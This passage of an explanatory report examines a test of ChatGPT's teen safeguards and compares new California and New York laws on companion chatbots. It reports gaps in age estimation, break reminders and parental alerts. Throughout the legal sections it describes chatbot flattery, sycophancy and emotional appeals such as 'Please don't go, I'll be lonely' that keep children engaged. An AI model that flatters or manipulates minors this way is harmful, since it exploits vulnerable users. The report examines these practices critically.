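OpenAI relies on age estimation to identify teenagers who give a false age. The software uses signals such as the topics a user discusses and the times of day they are active. To test it, the institute registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and used them as a young teenager would. Over seven days, during and after school hours, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts about homework, puberty, locker combinations and asking parents for lifts. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teenage mode.

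A parent who saw ChatGPT address a child as a 13-year-old might easily assume that the protections were on.

One reason for OpenAI not to act on a single remark is that any method that catches more minors also wrongly flags more adults. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to minors. If the software catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 4% of the adults, it moves 40 minors and 38 adults to the teenage mode. Those adults then have to prove their age to get out. A setting that flags fewer accounts might wrongly flag only 1% of the adults, about 10 people, but miss 25 of the minors.

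Putting a 13-year-old in the adult mode is a worse mistake than putting an adult in the teenage mode. The 13-year-old loses the protections without knowing it, while the adult loses some features until they verify their age. When a user has repeatedly said they are 13, the cautious choice would be to apply the teenage rules while the software is still estimating their age.

### Breaks, alerts and hours that a parent sets

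In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two break reminders. Each appeared in a single chat of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. No reminder appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat rather than total time on ChatGPT, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each topic may never see one.

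Parents' settings were also easy to escape. A teenager could get around Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone, and leave the tutoring mode during Study Hours by deleting "@study" from the start of a message. Fried (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* that OpenAI deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave, after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is defensible for a study aid, but parents would reasonably expect Quiet Hours to be enforced.

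On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Across the weeks of ordinary testing, before and after the launch, the institute received four alerts. It concluded that the system reacts to a long history of worrying chats rather than to how serious a single message is.

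### OpenAI's objections, and who pays the tester

OpenAI denies that the test shows how its safeguards work in practice. Fried reports three objections to the method:

- **Alerts:** Much of the testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.
- **Age estimation:** The software can take up to two weeks to reach a prediction. Meanwhile, users get some extra protection, though less than in the teenage mode.
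- **Referrals:** OpenAI's own data, from far more conversations, show that ChatGPT displayed hotlines to under-18s more often during the period.

The objection about alerts is partly valid. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI says are necessary, but others had been linked for longer, and none produced an alert. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reading a draft of the report, so parents could not have known about it either.

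The objection about age is stronger, since a seven-day test doesn't cover what happens on day fourteen. But the objection is hardly reassuring, because a child can have many personal conversations in two weeks.

The hotline figures don't necessarily conflict. The institute measured the share of replies to a fixed set of prompts that included a hotline, while OpenAI counted how many times real users were shown one. That count could rise because more teenagers wrote about suicide. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of serious messages that received a hotline in reply.

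The tester also has interests that might affect its ratings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses this and says it has full editorial independence. Common Sense Media also campaigns for regulation, and according to the New York State Senate, it worked closely on New York's chatbot bill. The institute might be lenient because of the industry money or harsh because of the campaigning. Its rating was not lenient, and it published many of its prompts and the replies, so readers can judge them.

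### What other developers do

The assurances a Meta spokesperson gave Education Week (2025) mostly concern which subjects its chatbots discuss. The spokesperson said Meta trains its AIs to avoid age-inappropriate discussion of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to expert help. This doesn't specify how the chatbots should talk about other subjects. Anthropic and Character.AI rely on age limits instead.

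OpenAI's approach is the most relevant to flattery and affection because it tries to change how the chatbot talks. It is also the hardest to carry out. A company can close a product in a day, but a chatbot has to follow a rule about tone in every reply, whatever the prompt, even if the user wants it to break the rule.

### A hundred studies and few tested safeguards

Academic research offers little help in choosing between these approaches, because researchers have tested few of the safeguards they propose. Saha and colleagues selected 100 studies, dated 2019 to 2026, from 735 papers on young people and AI. When researchers did evaluate a safeguard, they often measured how well the software performed a technical task rather than whether it protected anyone.

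A filter might correctly label 90% of risky messages and still protect no one if the chatbot then shows a warning that teenagers ignore. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and generative AI.

The review covers computing research, and 71 of its 100 papers come from a single conference series. It leaves out psychology and medical journals and companies' unpublished tests, so some safeguards may have better evidence behind them than the review suggests. The institute's test of ChatGPT has the limitation that Saha and colleagues describe. It measured what ChatGPT wrote to adult testers, and nobody knows whether real teenagers became less attached to ChatGPT after August.

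### California

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law defines a companion chatbot by whether it gives human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs". This definition can cover general assistants as well as companion apps. The law exempts stand-alone devices only if they neither sustain a relationship nor elicit emotional responses, so a talking robot that looks frightened when a child leaves would probably not be exempt.

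The text reproduced by the law firm Sidley requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Few chats last that long, and the rule would not require any reminder for a girl who talked to a character for two hours every night.

In September 2026 the governor signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. From 1 July 2027, according to the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of these things with a minor, among others:

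- claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human"
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child "needs to return frequently"
- presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

The default settings may do more than this list. Notifications are off, a session lasts at most an hour, and a minor gets two hours a day across all of one operator's companion chatbots. Memory of earlier chats is also off, with somewhat looser rules from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings, so a teenager whose parents never link an account keeps the strictest version. The limits apply equally to a boy who is writing a long story and one who can't stop chatting, and either could switch to another company's chatbot.

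A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so empty praise alone would not qualify. Operators must also have an independent audit, but the first is not due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million, which probably include the makers of most companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

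SB 1119 deletes the older law's duties towards known minors (official digest, published by CalMatters, 2026), and the deletion has no delayed date. If the bill takes effect on 1 January, as California laws normally do, the three-hour reminder will lapse for six months before its replacement starts.

### New York

New York's law comes into force sooner, on 1 January 2027, and is broader. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026. It covers any generative AI system that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, with narrow exceptions such as customer service. The text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to minors. They include outputs that:

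- suggest the chatbot is a character that is human, alive or has human emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present personal opinions or emotional appeals
- "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user"
- contain "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user.

An operator must treat every user as a minor until it has confirmed by an approved method that the user is an adult, and the user's own claim is not enough. This closes the loophole that the institute's 19-year-old accounts exposed, but adults will have to prove their age to get the ordinary version.

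Some of the clauses apply to harmless or useful replies. The law appears to rule out much ordinary role-play, because even a pirate who tells a child he is hungry is a character with human feelings. "I think the horse's legs need to be further apart" is honest feedback on a drawing, but it is arguably also a personal opinion. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. A child mentions a peanut allergy, then asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to warn the child, because the law restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions.

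The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would also cover tutors, reading aids and language apps, which pose none of the dangers of companions. The final exceptions only partly address this objection. They exempt a research or technical tool if it can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant that helps with algebra is still covered. But exempting general assistants would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

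The two states also treat occasional lapses differently. In California, an operator that took reasonable measures has a defence if its chatbot still gives one gushing reply. New York's definition applies to a feature that produces such output "at any point" in an interaction, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Suppose a chatbot sends minors in New York a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is flattering. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. A court may well read the law less harshly, but a nervous company might still make its chatbot very dull or shut minors out.

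### Other states and countries

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in force and the other nine as starting in 2027. Most of the laws cover disclosure, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols and false claims to be a licensed professional. New York's legislature also passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, but bills in New York need the governor's signature to become law.

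States can also use existing laws. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such a case doesn't need a legal definition of flattery, but it takes years and usually begins after the harm has occurred. In October 2025, U.S. senators proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The bill's definition of AI companions covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction.

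Rules elsewhere focus on content or serious harm. Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, with age checks where necessary. The codes would not stop a chatbot from telling a child that it missed her. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar focus. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

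The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing manipulation. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if they materially distort the person's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm. The present evidence on minors could hardly support such a case against a chatbot's sad goodbye, and even less against its use of emoji. In November 2025 the European Parliament also passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

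### Could a regulator apply these tests to an emoji or a question?

No court has yet interpreted the California or New York test. On a plain reading, the tests would apply to some invented messages as follows.

| Message to a ten-year-old | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "The Moon is 384,000 km away 🚀" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "You're a maths genius!" after a wrong sum | Covered | Covered |
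| "Please don't go, I'll be lonely" | Covered | Covered |
| "Sleep well, I'll be thinking of you ❤️" | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| "What are you afraid of at night?" during a bedtime story | Probably allowed | Probably covered |
| "Which school do you go to?" | Allowed, with limits on using the answer | Probably allowed |
| "Want to hear my secret trick?" | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

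Neither law has a clause about emoji, which seems right, because the words around a heart usually decide the case.

Personal questions are harder to regulate. New York's clause applies to questions about emotions, so it covers a question about night-time fears but not one about the name of a child's school, which is much more useful to a stranger. California limits what the company can do with the answer and prohibits selling it, but does not restrict the question itself. That protects a child's privacy better than a list of forbidden topics, and it leaves a chatbot free to ask an upset child what happened.

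Neither law covers a teaser such as "Want to hear my secret trick?", which doesn't claim feelings, flatter the child or urge the child to come back. New York has a clause on engagement, but it applies only to outputs that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could comply with every clause on affection and still use the device that, in the farewell experiments with adults, kept people chatting longest and annoyed them least.

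Judging single messages will always produce disputes. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Measuring patterns across many messages would be more practical. A regulator could send a chatbot 100 correct sums and 100 wrong ones from a child's account and compare the praise. If "brilliant" appeared as often after the wrong answers as after the right ones, the praise would be out of proportion. To test the effect of teasers, the regulator could require the operator to remove them from half of its young users' chats for a month and report the results.
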